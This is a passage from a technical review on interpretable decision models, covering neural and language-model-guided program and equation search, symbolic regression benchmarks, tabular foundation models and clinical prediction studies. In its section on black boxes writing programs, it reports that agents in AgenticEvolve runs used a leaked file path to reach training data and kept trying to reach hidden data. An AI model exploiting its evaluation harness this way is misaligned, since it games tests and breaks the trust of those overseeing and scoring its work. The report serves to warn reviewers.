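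On their own, the rules missed far more questions than the network did, and adding them to the network changed nothing. The improvement came only after doctors edited the rules, for example by adding "conception" and "family way" to the words for pregnancy. The doctors could do this because the language was simple enough for them to write in. Even in the combined system, the network alone decides every case where its confidence is at least 0.6. The network dates from 2020, and a current language model would probably beat the unedited rules by more.

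### Scoring unfinished programs with a neural network

NEAR, a method from Shah and colleagues, estimates how good an unfinished program can become. It fills each gap with a neural network, trains the networks on the data and records the program's error rate. A large enough network can imitate any code that might later fill its gap, so the recorded error rate is roughly the lowest that any completion could reach.

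The unfinished program "if heavy bleeding then green else RULE" sends patients with heavy bleeding to the back of the queue, and a network in place of RULE can't correct that. If the error rate stays at 18%, the 0.05 penalty for the five lines used so far means that no completion is likely to have a total penalty below 0.23. The best complete program has a total of 0.22, so the computer drops this one and the millions of programs that begin the same way.

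In general, NEAR ranks an unfinished program *u* by

$$f(u) = g(u) + h(u)$$

where *g* is the cost of the lines used so far and *h* is the error rate with networks in the gaps. Let *J*(*u*) be the true cost of the best way to finish *u*. If *h* never exceeds *J* by more than a small amount ε, a standard search called A*, which always continues with the lowest-ranked program, comes within ε of the best possible cost *C\**. When A* returns a program *G*, either *G* is optimal or some unfinished program *u* on the way to the optimum is still waiting. A* chose *G* first, so

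$$\text{cost}(G) \le g(u)+h(u) \le g(u)+J(u)+\varepsilon = C^*+\varepsilon$$

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, which nobody knows in practice. If a network trains badly, *h* is too high and the search may discard the start of the best program.

NEAR also changes the meaning of "if". To fit the constants by gradient descent, it replaces the jump between two branches with a blend:

$$\sigma(\beta a)\,b + \bigl(1-\sigma(\beta a)\bigr)\,c$$

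Here *a* is the value that the condition compares with zero, *b* and *c* are the outputs of the two branches, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the seizure score. With *a* = 0.5 and β = 1, the output is 62% of *b* and 38% of *c*. A larger β moves the output closer to that of a single branch. A reviewer who reads the printed "if" as an ordinary branch would misunderstand the program, unless the developers have restored ordinary branches and retested it.

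Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on recordings of animals and basketball players. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Method | Mouse sniffing | Fruit-fly behaviour | Who has the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| NEAR (branch-and-bound version) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

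NEAR beat the older searches on all three tasks, most clearly on sniffing, but never quite matched the neural network. Its better programs were also longer. With a higher penalty for length, NEAR found a sniffing program of depth 2 with an F1 of 0.22. That program uses only the mice's positions in the cage, and a biologist would immediately reject it. A program of depth 8 reached 0.46 by combining position, speed and distance, but the team admits that it is harder to interpret.

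### Language models that write the code

All of these searches treat "heart rate" as an arbitrary label. A language model has been trained on medical textbooks, so it will probably try a rule early on that combines a fast pulse with low blood pressure.

The newer systems use a language model in a loop. The system puts a description of the task and a few high-scoring programs into a prompt, and the model returns a modified program. Ordinary software, called the test harness or evaluator, runs this program on data and scores it. The best programs go into an archive, which supplies the example programs for later prompts.

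*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new mathematical constructions and a new rule for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve extended the approach to a wider range of algorithms. LLM-SR applied it to equations, using a language model to write an equation's form as a Python function and a numerical optimiser to fit the constants. OpenEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve adds a filter that rejects candidates that are not novel enough.

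In these systems, the language model normally has to write each program without running anything. Peng and colleagues' AgenticEvolve lets the model run up to ten experiments before it submits a candidate. On a standard set of bin-packing problems, FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum. AgenticEvolve's rules used 2.9 to 4.1% more than that minimum on average, depending on the language model. Each run cost under $5 on average.

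A language model can also steer the search without writing any formulas. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the model plans the search and PySR, the evolutionary system described earlier, builds the equations. On a benchmark of physics equations, 95.8% of the combined system's predictions were within 10% of the true value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for LLM-SR. The ranking is uncertain because the results varied so much from problem to problem. But the combined system used about 4% as many tokens (word fragments) as LLM-SR. Because PySR builds the equations, its limits on operators and size apply to every formula the system returns.

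Several systems build decision trees or rules from tables. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives a language model tools for finding splits, pruning and editing branches. The resulting trees were more accurate than those from CART, the classic tree-building algorithm. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) is for cases with only a few labelled examples. It prompts a language model for rules based on general knowledge, then uses the examples to arrange them into a tree.

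*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the triage grammar above. Its language allows single-input tests joined by "and", "or" and "not". A program either follows if-then branches to a class or adds up points for each condition that holds and compares the total with a threshold. The language model first lists expected effects and plausible thresholds, using the column names and the researchers' description of the task. It then writes a first program from this list and statistics on each column of the table.

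In each later round, the language model receives a sample of the training patients whom the current program misclassifies and a sample of those whom the previous version got right and the current one gets wrong. It then revises the code. The system keeps every valid version, including those that lowered performance, and picks the final one by its results on validation patients, which the language model never receives. It follows a single line of revisions, so it has no population in the evolutionary sense. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods, with the clearest advantage on small or very unbalanced datasets. The prompts contain individual patients' data, which matters for a hospital if an outside company runs the language model.

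### LLM-SRBench and the problem of memorised equations

A language model that returns the correct formula for kinetic energy may have remembered it without using the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 239 problems meant to rule this out.

For 111 of the problems, they took textbook physics equations and swapped the target with one of the inputs. For example, kinetic energy is usually written as $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, but a problem of this type would ask for the speed, so the answer is $v = \sqrt{2E/m}$. They kept only equations that software could solve for the new target, and excluded those that a language model could answer without any data.

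The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. The equation for a chemical reaction, for example, might include a standard term such as $-kA^2$ and an invented one such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$, where *A* is a concentration. The language model GPT-4o generated the terms and checked that they were new, a numerical solver confirmed that the equations had solutions, and two experts judged whether they were plausible.

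The main measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which a system finds the right form of the equation, regardless of the constants. GPT-4o marks the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 94.6% of 130 problems. In the original tests, LLM-SR had the best result on the rearranged equations, 31.5%. Shojaee and colleagues report a best result of 28.1% on the invented equations, but their results table shows that figure only for materials science. Across all 128 invented equations, the best system solved about 14%.

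Scores have risen steeply since then. *FunctionEvolve* (Xia, Zhu and Yan, 2026) combined Claude Opus 4.6 with small edits to expression trees and more careful fitting of constants. It found the exact form for 107 of the 129 problems in the current invented set (82.9%) when any of 50 candidates could count, but its top choice was correct for only 55.8%. The lower figure is the better guide to what a user would get on real hospital data, where nobody knows the true formula. For the rearranged equations, *InsightSR* (2026) raised the share with predictions within 10% of the true values from 50.5% to 80.2%, although an equation can pass that test with the wrong form.

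These gains may not all come from scientific knowledge. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) compared candidates from a prepared bank with those from a language model. The bank solved about 100 of the 129 invented problems to within 1%, while two language-model versions solved 64 and 53. Adding the language model's candidates to the bank's did not improve the results. Success on the invented problems may therefore depend mostly on having the right building blocks. Small language models, which a hospital could run on its own machines, do much worse in some fields. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports that LLM-SR with an 8-billion-parameter model solved 6.8% of the physics problems to within 1%.

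Language models that can analyse the data do better than those that only propose equations. Xia et al. (2026), in *SR-Scientist*, gave a language model tools for data analysis and beat earlier methods by 6 to 35 percentage points. Peng and colleagues then compared five systems on 12 of the invented problems:

| System | Accurate outside the training range | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 | 11 |
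| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 8 | 6 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 | 6 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 3 |
| PySR | 1 | 1 |

"Correct form" here includes formulas with negligible extra terms. Each system had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little.

An accurate formula can still have the wrong form. On one problem, AgenticEvolve without experiments reached an R² of 0.999999998 outside the training range with an incorrect equation. In three materials problems, no method could have recovered the full equation from the data, because temperature rose by exactly 5 degrees with every 0.01 of strain. The same problem occurs in hospital data when two measurements always change together. The effect of one may then appear in the formula as an effect of the other, and no accuracy test on similar patients will detect the error.

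A hospital can use a published triage score that a language model has memorised, provided the score fits the local patients. The benchmark still excludes memorised answers because they don't show how well a system would perform where no published score exists.

### When a black box writes the program but does not run it

The finished triage program runs without the language model, so it will give the same patient the same level next year even if the model's developer has changed or withdrawn the model. The reviewer can therefore ignore the model's weights, its training data and any explanations it generated for the program's design, and can check whether the program uses a patient's age just by looking for age in the code.

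This holds for a small language like the one above, but less reliably for ordinary Python. Of the 90 final programs in Peng and colleagues' packing and scheduling tests, four tuned their own parameters on start-up within a time limit, so their behaviour can depend on how busy the computer is. The effect was tiny when the team reran the programs, but a reviewer who reads such code does not see the exact rule that will apply to patients. The triage grammar cannot express this kind of self-tuning.

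Length is also a problem, because a language model can produce code much faster than a person can check it. In those same tests, OpenEvolve could write programs of up to 10,000 characters, and the team turned off OpenEvolve's prompts to simplify because the score did not depend on length. They limited the equations to 30 nodes. Developers of a decision program need a similar limit from the start, since a search that rewards only accuracy does nothing to keep the code short.

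Names and comments can also mislead. A variable called `shock_risk` may depend mostly on age, and a hurried reviewer may trust the name without checking the calculation. In Xu and colleagues' system, the language model also writes a medical rationale for its first program. Automatic checks confirm that the code runs and has the right format, but they do not verify every path through it or whether the rationale is true. As a precaution, reviewers can remove the comments, give every intermediate variable a neutral name and see if the logic still makes sense. The triage grammar avoids the problem because its programs cannot define new names.

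The program may also exploit its developers' tests. In an early run of AgenticEvolve, an error message revealed a file path, and a candidate program used the path to find the training data. The team restricted the error messages, but in later runs the agents still tried to reach hidden data. An audit found that none succeeded, although the operating system would not have stopped them.

A formula can fit quirks of the data. On a population-growth problem, SR-Scientist found the right equation and then added a sine term that corrected for rounding in the stored time values. The term improved the fit but had nothing to do with population growth. A biologist could spot such a term in a short formula but would probably miss it in 300 lines of code.

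Reviewers therefore need the test harness code as well as the program. They also need results from a final test on new patients, whose records the developers kept on a machine that the generated code could not reach.

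## Accuracy on tables of numbers and categories

Before a hospital or bank replaces a black-box model, it needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. Most decisions under mandatory oversight start from a table with one row per person. Researchers usually measure accuracy on such tables with benchmarks, which run many methods on many datasets under the same rules. The estimated loss depends heavily on which datasets and methods a benchmark includes.

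### Formulas ahead of boosted trees in 2021

For several years, the best evidence for symbolic regression came from SRBench, a benchmark La Cava and colleagues published in 2021. They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 122 datasets with numerical targets. They trained each method on 75% of a dataset's rows and tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times per dataset with different random splits.

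Operon, the C++ system that attaches a weight to every input, had the highest test R², and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. Three more genetic programming methods came next, followed by XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, in fifth place. Four of the five best symbolic methods produced formulas 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the tree ensembles. The exception was SBP-GP, which was second in accuracy and whose settings allowed up to 5,000 nodes. The best trade-offs between accuracy and size came from Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR, which uses a neural network to propose formulas.

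A model can be smaller than a tree ensemble and still be too large for a person to follow. Operon's settings allowed 25 or 50 nodes, not counting the weights on the inputs, and few nurses could work through 50 nodes at a bedside.

### What the 2021 result rested on

Only 46 of the 122 datasets contained real observations. The other 76 came from simulations or fixed functions, many of them from a family named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. The standard Friedman function is

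$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}$$

In the Friedman datasets, the target is a short formula made of operations that symbolic regression systems routinely try. Any other columns in the table are irrelevant. Boosted trees have to approximate the formula's sine and parabola with many small steps, so they start at a disadvantage. Aldeia and colleagues later reported that Friedman variants make up half of the 122 datasets.

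La Cava's team examined the problem themselves and found that the leading methods performed more similarly on the datasets outside the Friedman family. They also found a group of real datasets where plain linear models did well and Operon was mediocre. An organisation that wants a readable model for data like that does not need an evolutionary search.

The competitors were also weaker than they could have been. The only ordinary neural network was a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers like the seizure network. It finished 18th of 21 methods, just ahead of linear regression. The team tuned its activation function and training algorithm but not the number or width of its layers. For XGBoost, they tuned the learning rate and the number of trees but not their depth. They also cut larger training sets to 10,000 rows, removing data that a flexible model could have used.

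The tuning limits, however, favoured XGBoost, which had a grid of 450 settings, while each symbolic method could try at most six. The 2021 results are good evidence that evolved formulas could compete with moderately tuned boosted trees, especially where the underlying relation was smooth, but they provide little evidence about well-tuned neural networks.

### The 2025 edition and its missing competitors

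The SRBench project now tells researchers to use its 2025 edition instead of the 2021 tables. For that edition, Aldeia's team ran 25 symbolic methods 30 times each on 24 datasets. Twelve of these came from the 2021 collection. To choose them, the team dropped the datasets that were too easy, sorted the rest into 12 groups by size and by how earlier methods had performed on them, and took one from each group. Three of the 12 are Friedman datasets.

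No method was best overall. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the highest scorers, but some methods that scored poorly overall were the best on a particular dataset. An organisation therefore has to try several systems on its own data. That may take some engineering, since Aldeia's team had to fix bugs in most of the programs and found that few were actively maintained.

The headline scores are optimistic because they use the best test result from each method's 30 runs. If a method's test R² is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 30 runs will average about 0.70. A hospital that runs a program 30 times can't choose the best run this way, because it doesn't yet know the outcomes of its future patients. Luck matters most on small tables, and the smallest one here has 47 rows, which leaves about 12 for testing.

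The other 12 datasets come from physics and astronomy, mostly from laws that are already known. Only one method recovered one of the laws, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period of their pulsation. Kepler's third law, which links a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, shows what can go wrong. Of the best formulas for Kepler's six planets, the one nearest to the true law in size and accuracy was

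$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$$

where *a* is the distance and both quantities are in standardised units. Its R² is 1.00. But the tanh function levels off, so no planet's year could ever exceed 2.76 units, while under Kepler's law the year keeps getting longer with distance. The formula is nearly perfect for the planets in the table and badly wrong for any planet much farther out.

All 25 methods in the 2025 edition produce formulas. None is a boosted-tree model or a neural network that makes the predictions itself, so the results compare symbolic methods only with each other and don't measure the accuracy gap.

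### Readable models against each other

In 2026, Billa and colleagues compared evolved formulas with other readable models, testing 16 methods on 216 datasets. Of these datasets, 137 had numerical targets and 79 had yes-or-no outcomes. PySR represented symbolic regression and had five minutes on one processor core for each final fit.

For numerical targets, explainable boosting machines had the best average rank. PySR was in the next group, with polynomial regression and a neural version of the explainable boosting machine. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. The difference in R² between PySR and the explainable boosting machines was not statistically significant, even though PySR has to fit everything into one printable formula.

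PySR did particularly well on small tables and strongly non-linear relations, but its ranking fell as the number of rows grew. Billa's team suspected a lack of computing time. Tripling it on ten large datasets changed almost nothing. The chosen formulas stayed very short however much data PySR had. PySR's default rule for picking a formula from the Pareto front penalises length, even when thousands of rows could support a longer one. A user can choose a longer formula by hand, though it will be somewhat harder to read.

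The team also tested the models on data unlike the training data. For numerical targets, they left out one quarter of the range of outcomes during training and tested on that quarter. For example, a model might train on patients who stayed up to ten days, then predict longer stays. Explainable boosting machines, their neural relative and PySR still performed best. Decision trees and polynomial regression dropped relative to the other models. This is unsurprising because a tree can only predict averages of outcomes it has already seen, and high powers in a polynomial grow quickly outside the range of the data.

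These are only rankings, so the best model may still be too inaccurate to use. The test also omits other changes that come with a move to a new hospital, such as different equipment or recording habits.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa's team found no stable ranking of models. Explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' results overlapped. Changing the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two did not produce a clear ranking either. The team had almost no success predicting the best model from a dataset's size, class balance and other characteristics. They advise training several models and comparing them.

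Billa's team ran PySR only on numerical outcomes, which is an important limit because triage, lending and bail mostly involve yes-or-no outcomes. The regression results may also overstate PySR's accuracy. Billa's team describe all 216 datasets as real, but they used the same repository as SRBench. It holds 271 regression datasets, or 141 without the 130 physics datasets that La Cava's team added. That is only four more than Billa's team used for regression, so many of the synthetic Friedman datasets may still be among theirs.

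The study also includes no black-box models, so its results can inform the choice between readable models but not the decision to give up a black box.

### How far the black boxes have moved

Black boxes have improved a great deal since 2021, mainly because of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. The user gives the network the labelled training rows and a new row, and it predicts the new row's label without adjusting its weights, much as a language model continues a prompt.

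The main benchmark for such models is *TabArena*. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 datasets from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks, discarding duplicates, artificial data, very small tables and tasks that did not correspond to a real prediction problem.

TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

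$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. In 2025, Erickson's team found that boosted trees were still strong, that well-tuned neural networks had caught up with them, and that foundation models were ahead on small tables.

The foundation models have since extended their lead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) appeared in May and can handle up to a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September and took first place on TabArena:

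| Model | Elo | Avoidable error, numerical targets | Avoidable error, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1474 | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1404 | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1352 | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 13.0% | 22.5% |

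"Thinking" is a version that uses more computation on each table, and each tuned entry averages several versions of the model. Avoidable error is the average reduction in error from switching to the best model for each dataset.

TabPFN-3.5's lead of 514 Elo points over tuned XGBoost corresponds to winning about 95% of comparisons, but Elo doesn't measure how large each win is. For numerical targets, error is the typical size of a miss. If XGBoost has an R² of 0.60 and a better model's misses are 10% smaller, the better model's R² is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9², or about 0.68. For yes-or-no outcomes, error is 1 minus the AUROC, so a 20% reduction would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84. Both gains could matter in a hospital. But the same 20% reduction would raise an AUROC of 0.997 by less than 0.001, which would make a difference to hardly any patients.

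TabArena covers only data for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, adds datasets in which the test rows come from a later period or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. On these datasets, and on very large tables, tuned multilayer perceptrons still have the highest ratings. TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later periods for tables of up to 100,000 rows. A risk score usually has to work on next year's patients and often at other hospitals, so these results are closer to real use than the main TabArena ranking. The leaders here are also black boxes, so the results do not help the case for formulas.

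The readable models are harder to rank. TabArena's original 16 models include explainable boosting machines and linear models, but no symbolic regression. Prior Labs' September 2026 tables omit both of these readable models. SRBench 2025 and Billa's study include no black-box models, so none of these benchmarks compares an evolved formula with a current foundation model on the same data.

Combining the benchmarks does not fill this gap, because Operon beat XGBoost on mostly artificial data with light tuning, while TabPFN-3.5 beat XGBoost on real data with heavy tuning. At most, one can infer that the best black box now probably beats the best short formula on more tables than it did in 2021, by a margin that varies a lot.

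An organisation can measure the accuracy gap between formulas and neural networks on its own data with fairly little effort. TabPFN-3.5, a neural network, needs no tuning and takes a few seconds per thousand rows on a graphics processor. A bank could run it once to see what accuracy is possible and compare that with the accuracy of its best formula, without ever using the network for a decision.

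### Why the gap is often small

In many tables, a few columns carry most of the information. The seizure score, for example, uses only six findings and nearly matched the network. Billa's team found that all methods perform about equally well when a single input correlates strongly with the target, and that the number of columns has little effect on how hard a dataset is. Once a formula includes the few inputs that matter, a black box can improve on it only by using the remaining ones.

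If patients with similar measurements have similar outcomes, the relation has no sudden jumps, so a short expression can also usually fit it closely over the range of the data. Where the relation is close to a straight line, a weighted sum is enough.

Noise limits the accuracy of every model and narrows the gap between them. Suppose the length of a hospital stay has a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from factors missing from the data, such as whether a relative can collect the patient. Even a perfect model would have an R² of 0.40. A formula that captures 90% of the predictable part would reach 0.36, trailing the perfect model by 0.04. Without noise, it would trail by 0.10.

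Noise also makes complexity expensive. For a model that is linear in its constants, the expected squared error on new cases is roughly

$$\sigma^2 + b + \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *b* is the error that remains because the model's form is too simple, *p* is the number of fitted constants and *n* is the number of training rows. The last term is the price of estimating the constants from noisy data. Take the hospital stays again, with σ² = 60, and compare a short formula that has 5 constants and *b* = 7 with a flexible model that has 50 constants and *b* = 0:

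| Training rows | R² of short formula | R² of flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

With 300 patients, the short formula is more accurate even though its form is slightly wrong. The flexible model is clearly more accurate with 3,000, and more data would hardly help the formula. PySR's weaker results on larger tables fit this pattern. A small gap in a pilot study may therefore widen once the hospital has collected ten times as many records. Pretraining can also help the flexible model overtake the formula with less data, because a foundation model does not have to learn everything from the 300 patients.

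Research on foundation models suggests that predictions from tables rarely need long chains of computation. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half of the main processing blocks in each of eight such models with a single linear map. Across 163 standard classification datasets, the median loss in AUROC was at most 0.002. The shortened models are still far too large to read, so this doesn't show that a short formula would be as accurate, but it does suggest that the models' advantage comes from something other than great depth.

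When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only one block, the largest average loss for most of the networks was 0.128, on monks-2, a small artificial dataset in which a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first possible value. A sum of points with a single cut-off cannot express this rule, but a program that can count expresses it in one line. So a very short program may still solve a task that is hard for a shallow network, if the language includes the right operation.

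### When a simple model is likely to exist

Rudin's claim that accurate simple models usually exist also has a mathematical form. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, measure the size of the Rashomon set. In a large class *F* of models, the Rashomon ratio is the share of models whose error *L* is within a margin θ of that of the best model, *f\**:

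$$\rho = \frac{\left|\{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\theta\}\right|}{|F|}$$

Suppose that *m* of the models in *F* are simple and that they are spread through the class as if someone had drawn them at random. Each simple model then has a probability of about 1 − ρ of falling outside the Rashomon set, so the probability that at least one falls inside is about

$$1-(1-\rho)^m$$

If 1% of the models in the class are nearly optimal, the chance that at least one of 1,000 simple models is among them is about 99.996%. If only one model in a million is nearly optimal, that chance falls to 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on a large Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in the class that are nearly optimal.

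The argument also assumes that simple models are spread randomly among the complex ones. This is hard to defend, because simple models may all lack the same necessary feature. Semenova and her co-authors offer another version, which instead requires every complex model to have a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions, and the Rashomon set to be wide enough to contain such a neighbour. This is plausible for smooth relations but fails when the outcome depends on many inputs jointly. Suppose a case is positive if an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", with all combinations equally common. A model that leaves out any one input can then do no better than guessing, and an explainable boosting machine built from single inputs and pairs will also fail.

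Noise may explain why Rashomon sets are often large in practice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisy outcomes make complex models overfit, which leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. This applies to many tables from health care, lending and criminal justice, where chance and unrecorded circumstances strongly affect the outcome.

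Computing the Rashomon ratio is infeasible for most classes of model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several different algorithms instead, since similar accuracy among them suggests that the Rashomon set may be large. In 2021, boosted trees and the better formulas often had similar accuracy. There is less evidence of a large set where a foundation model is clearly more accurate than everything else. In those cases, a formula within 1% of the best boosted trees may no longer be within 1% of the best model available.

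The margin θ is also a choice. An analyst may consider a 0.01 difference in AUROC negligible, but across a million patients it could mean many missed diagnoses. Whoever is responsible for the decision should set the margin before seeing which models fall inside it.

When genetic programming finds no good short formula, exhaustive search can show whether one exists. *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms* (Fong and Motani, 2025) used exhaustive search on 34 SRBench datasets to find the best R² attainable at each formula length. If an evolved formula scores well below the best R² for its length, a better search could improve it. If a black box scores well above that R², no search will find a formula of that length that matches it using the same operators. The developers then need a longer formula, new operators or more informative inputs.

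## Accuracy in clinical prediction

The general benchmarks start from finished tables, but hospital data comes as visits, prescriptions, laboratory results and notes, which someone has to turn into columns before any method can fit a formula. Confirmed cases of a disease are also often scarce, because a doctor may have to read a whole chart to confirm each one. Both the preparation and the scarcity affect how formulas compare with black boxes in medicine.

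### Finding patients to screen for a hormone disorder

FEAT, which evolves a few features and combines them in a logistic model, had its main clinical test in the 2023 blood-pressure study. La Cava and colleagues wanted to find patients whom doctors should screen for primary aldosteronism, a treatable but often missed hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. Guidelines recommend screening people whose high blood pressure resists treatment or occurs with unexplained low potassium. Up to 20% of these patients have the disorder.

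The team used records from one large healthcare system, with 899 patients for training and 300 for the final test. Reviewers read the charts and recorded three diagnoses. The black-box model used for comparison was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The table gives each model's AUPRC on the test patients, with its size in brackets. The weighted sum is a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak inputs.

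| Diagnosis | FEAT | Random forest | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.99 (18) | 1.00 (67,276) | 1.00 (32) |
| High blood pressure with low potassium | 0.96 (8) | 0.96 (16,256) | 0.95 (29) |
| Treatment-resistant high blood pressure | 0.78 (11) | 0.90 (119,760) | 0.74 (130) |

For low potassium, a formula of size 8 did as well as a random forest 2,000 times as large. A weighted sum nearly matched both, so evolution mainly made the model shorter.

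For resistant high blood pressure, FEAT's formula clearly did worse than the forest. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 22 of every 100 patients it flags would be false alarms, compared with 10 for the forest. Yet La Cava and colleagues describe FEAT's AUPRC as only "slightly lower", based on their cross-validation results. They repeatedly trained on four fifths of the 899 patients and tested on the remaining fifth. The median scores in cross-validation were 0.69 for FEAT and 0.75 for the forest, a gap half as large as in the final test.

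The size of the gap is uncertain from both figures. The team added 100 patients to the test group because existing rules flagged them, so 24% of the group had the resistant form, compared with 11% in training. A higher share of positive cases raises AUPRC for any useful model and can change the gap between models. With only 73 positive cases, the 95% intervals were wide, from 0.69 to 0.85 for FEAT and from 0.84 to 0.94 for the forest. But even a gap of 0.06 means noticeably more false alarms, and the final test suggests the gap may be larger.

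The team chose a cut-off for practical use and estimated that 70% of the primary-care patients the formula flags would have resistant high blood pressure. The formula found 62% of patients with the condition in the randomly drawn part of the test group, down from 82% in training. In a practice of 1,000 patients, 75 of whom have the condition, it would flag about 66 people. About 46 of them would have resistant high blood pressure, and the formula would miss the other 29 patients who have it. About nine of those flagged would have the hormone disorder.

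Some of the false alarms were patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease. The larger weighted sum used heart-failure codes and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, to lower these patients' scores. Longer FEAT formulas contained similar terms, but the team did not choose them because they did worse on the validation patients. La Cava and colleagues think that with more training cases, they might have chosen a longer and more accurate formula.

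In another test, the team trained the models on 70% of the primary-care practices and tested them on the other 30%. For resistant high blood pressure, FEAT scored 0.77, almost the same as before, while the forest dropped by 0.05 to about 0.85. For low potassium, FEAT scored 0.92 and the forest 0.88. FEAT may have lost less because a short formula is less able to fit patterns specific to particular practices. However, the intervals overlap widely, and all the practices belonged to the same health system.

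Expert preparation of the inputs also made the task easier. Doctors diagnose resistant high blood pressure largely from blood-pressure readings and the number of drugs a patient takes. The team had already built inputs such as the number of visits at which a patient was on three blood-pressure drugs, and the strongest term in the final formula is of this kind. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that, in scores with whole-number points, adjusting the weights cannot recover a clinically meaningful quantity that is missing from the inputs.

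### Twenty-five diagnoses in intensive care

La Cava's team also tested FEAT without expert-built inputs, on 25 diagnoses in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They trained on 35,621 patients and tested on 6,281. The black box was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a patient's measurements in time order. FEAT and logistic regression can't do this, so they received summaries of each series. These are averages over the 25 diagnoses:

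| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10 inputs | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FEAT, 10 features | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, 100 inputs | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FEAT, 100 features | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.41 |

With ten features, FEAT clearly beat a logistic regression of the same length but trailed the neural network by 0.05 in AUROC. Using a hundred features narrowed that gap by only 0.02 and removed FEAT's main advantage, which is that a doctor can go through all ten terms of the smaller model. La Cava and colleagues concede that the larger models are unlikely to be as intuitive. At a hundred features, FEAT was also only 0.02 ahead of ordinary logistic regression, which is easier to fit and explain. The size of the trade-off varied a lot between diagnoses, so the averages are a poor guide to any single one.

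Black boxes have improved since 2023, but apparently less on clinical tables than on tables in general. In 2026, Cannistraci and Vogt compared tuned boosted trees with eight tabular foundation models on eight clinical datasets. XGBoost averaged an AUROC of 0.911, and the best foundation model, TabFM, averaged 0.914. XGBoost did better at predicting deaths in intensive care, with 0.819 against 0.811 in MIMIC-III and 0.792 against 0.771 in a second database, eICU. The foundation models used at most 3,000 example patients, which probably lowered their scores on these large datasets.

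Cannistraci and Vogt did not test any formulas, but their results suggest that tuned boosted trees are still hard to beat on tabular clinical data, and that a formula that matches them probably comes close to the best accuracy available.

### Copying a triage score

Brush, the system that adds if-then branches to formulas, achieved much higher figures. Aldeia and colleagues tested it on 10,000 emergency patients, with 77 inputs that included vital signs, the main complaint and earlier visits. One target was the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART) score, which is unrelated to the tree-building algorithm of the same name. The score adds up points for breathing rate, heart rate, diastolic blood pressure and age. Patients with 12 or more points, 9% of the total, counted as high-risk.

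| Model | AUPRC | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 8,390 |
| Decision tree | 0.99 | 38 |
| Brush | 0.99 | 74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 303 |
| FEAT | 0.69 | 61 |

The team calculated the labels from the same vital signs that the models received. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute gets 8 points, and a heart rate of 115 adds 4. That patient is labeled "high-risk" even if they soon went home healthy. The labels contain no noise, so some rule must fit them perfectly. The experiment therefore tests whether Brush can recover a known rule when only four of the 77 inputs matter. It does not show how well an evolved program would predict cardiac arrest, because that would require training on what happened to the patients afterwards.

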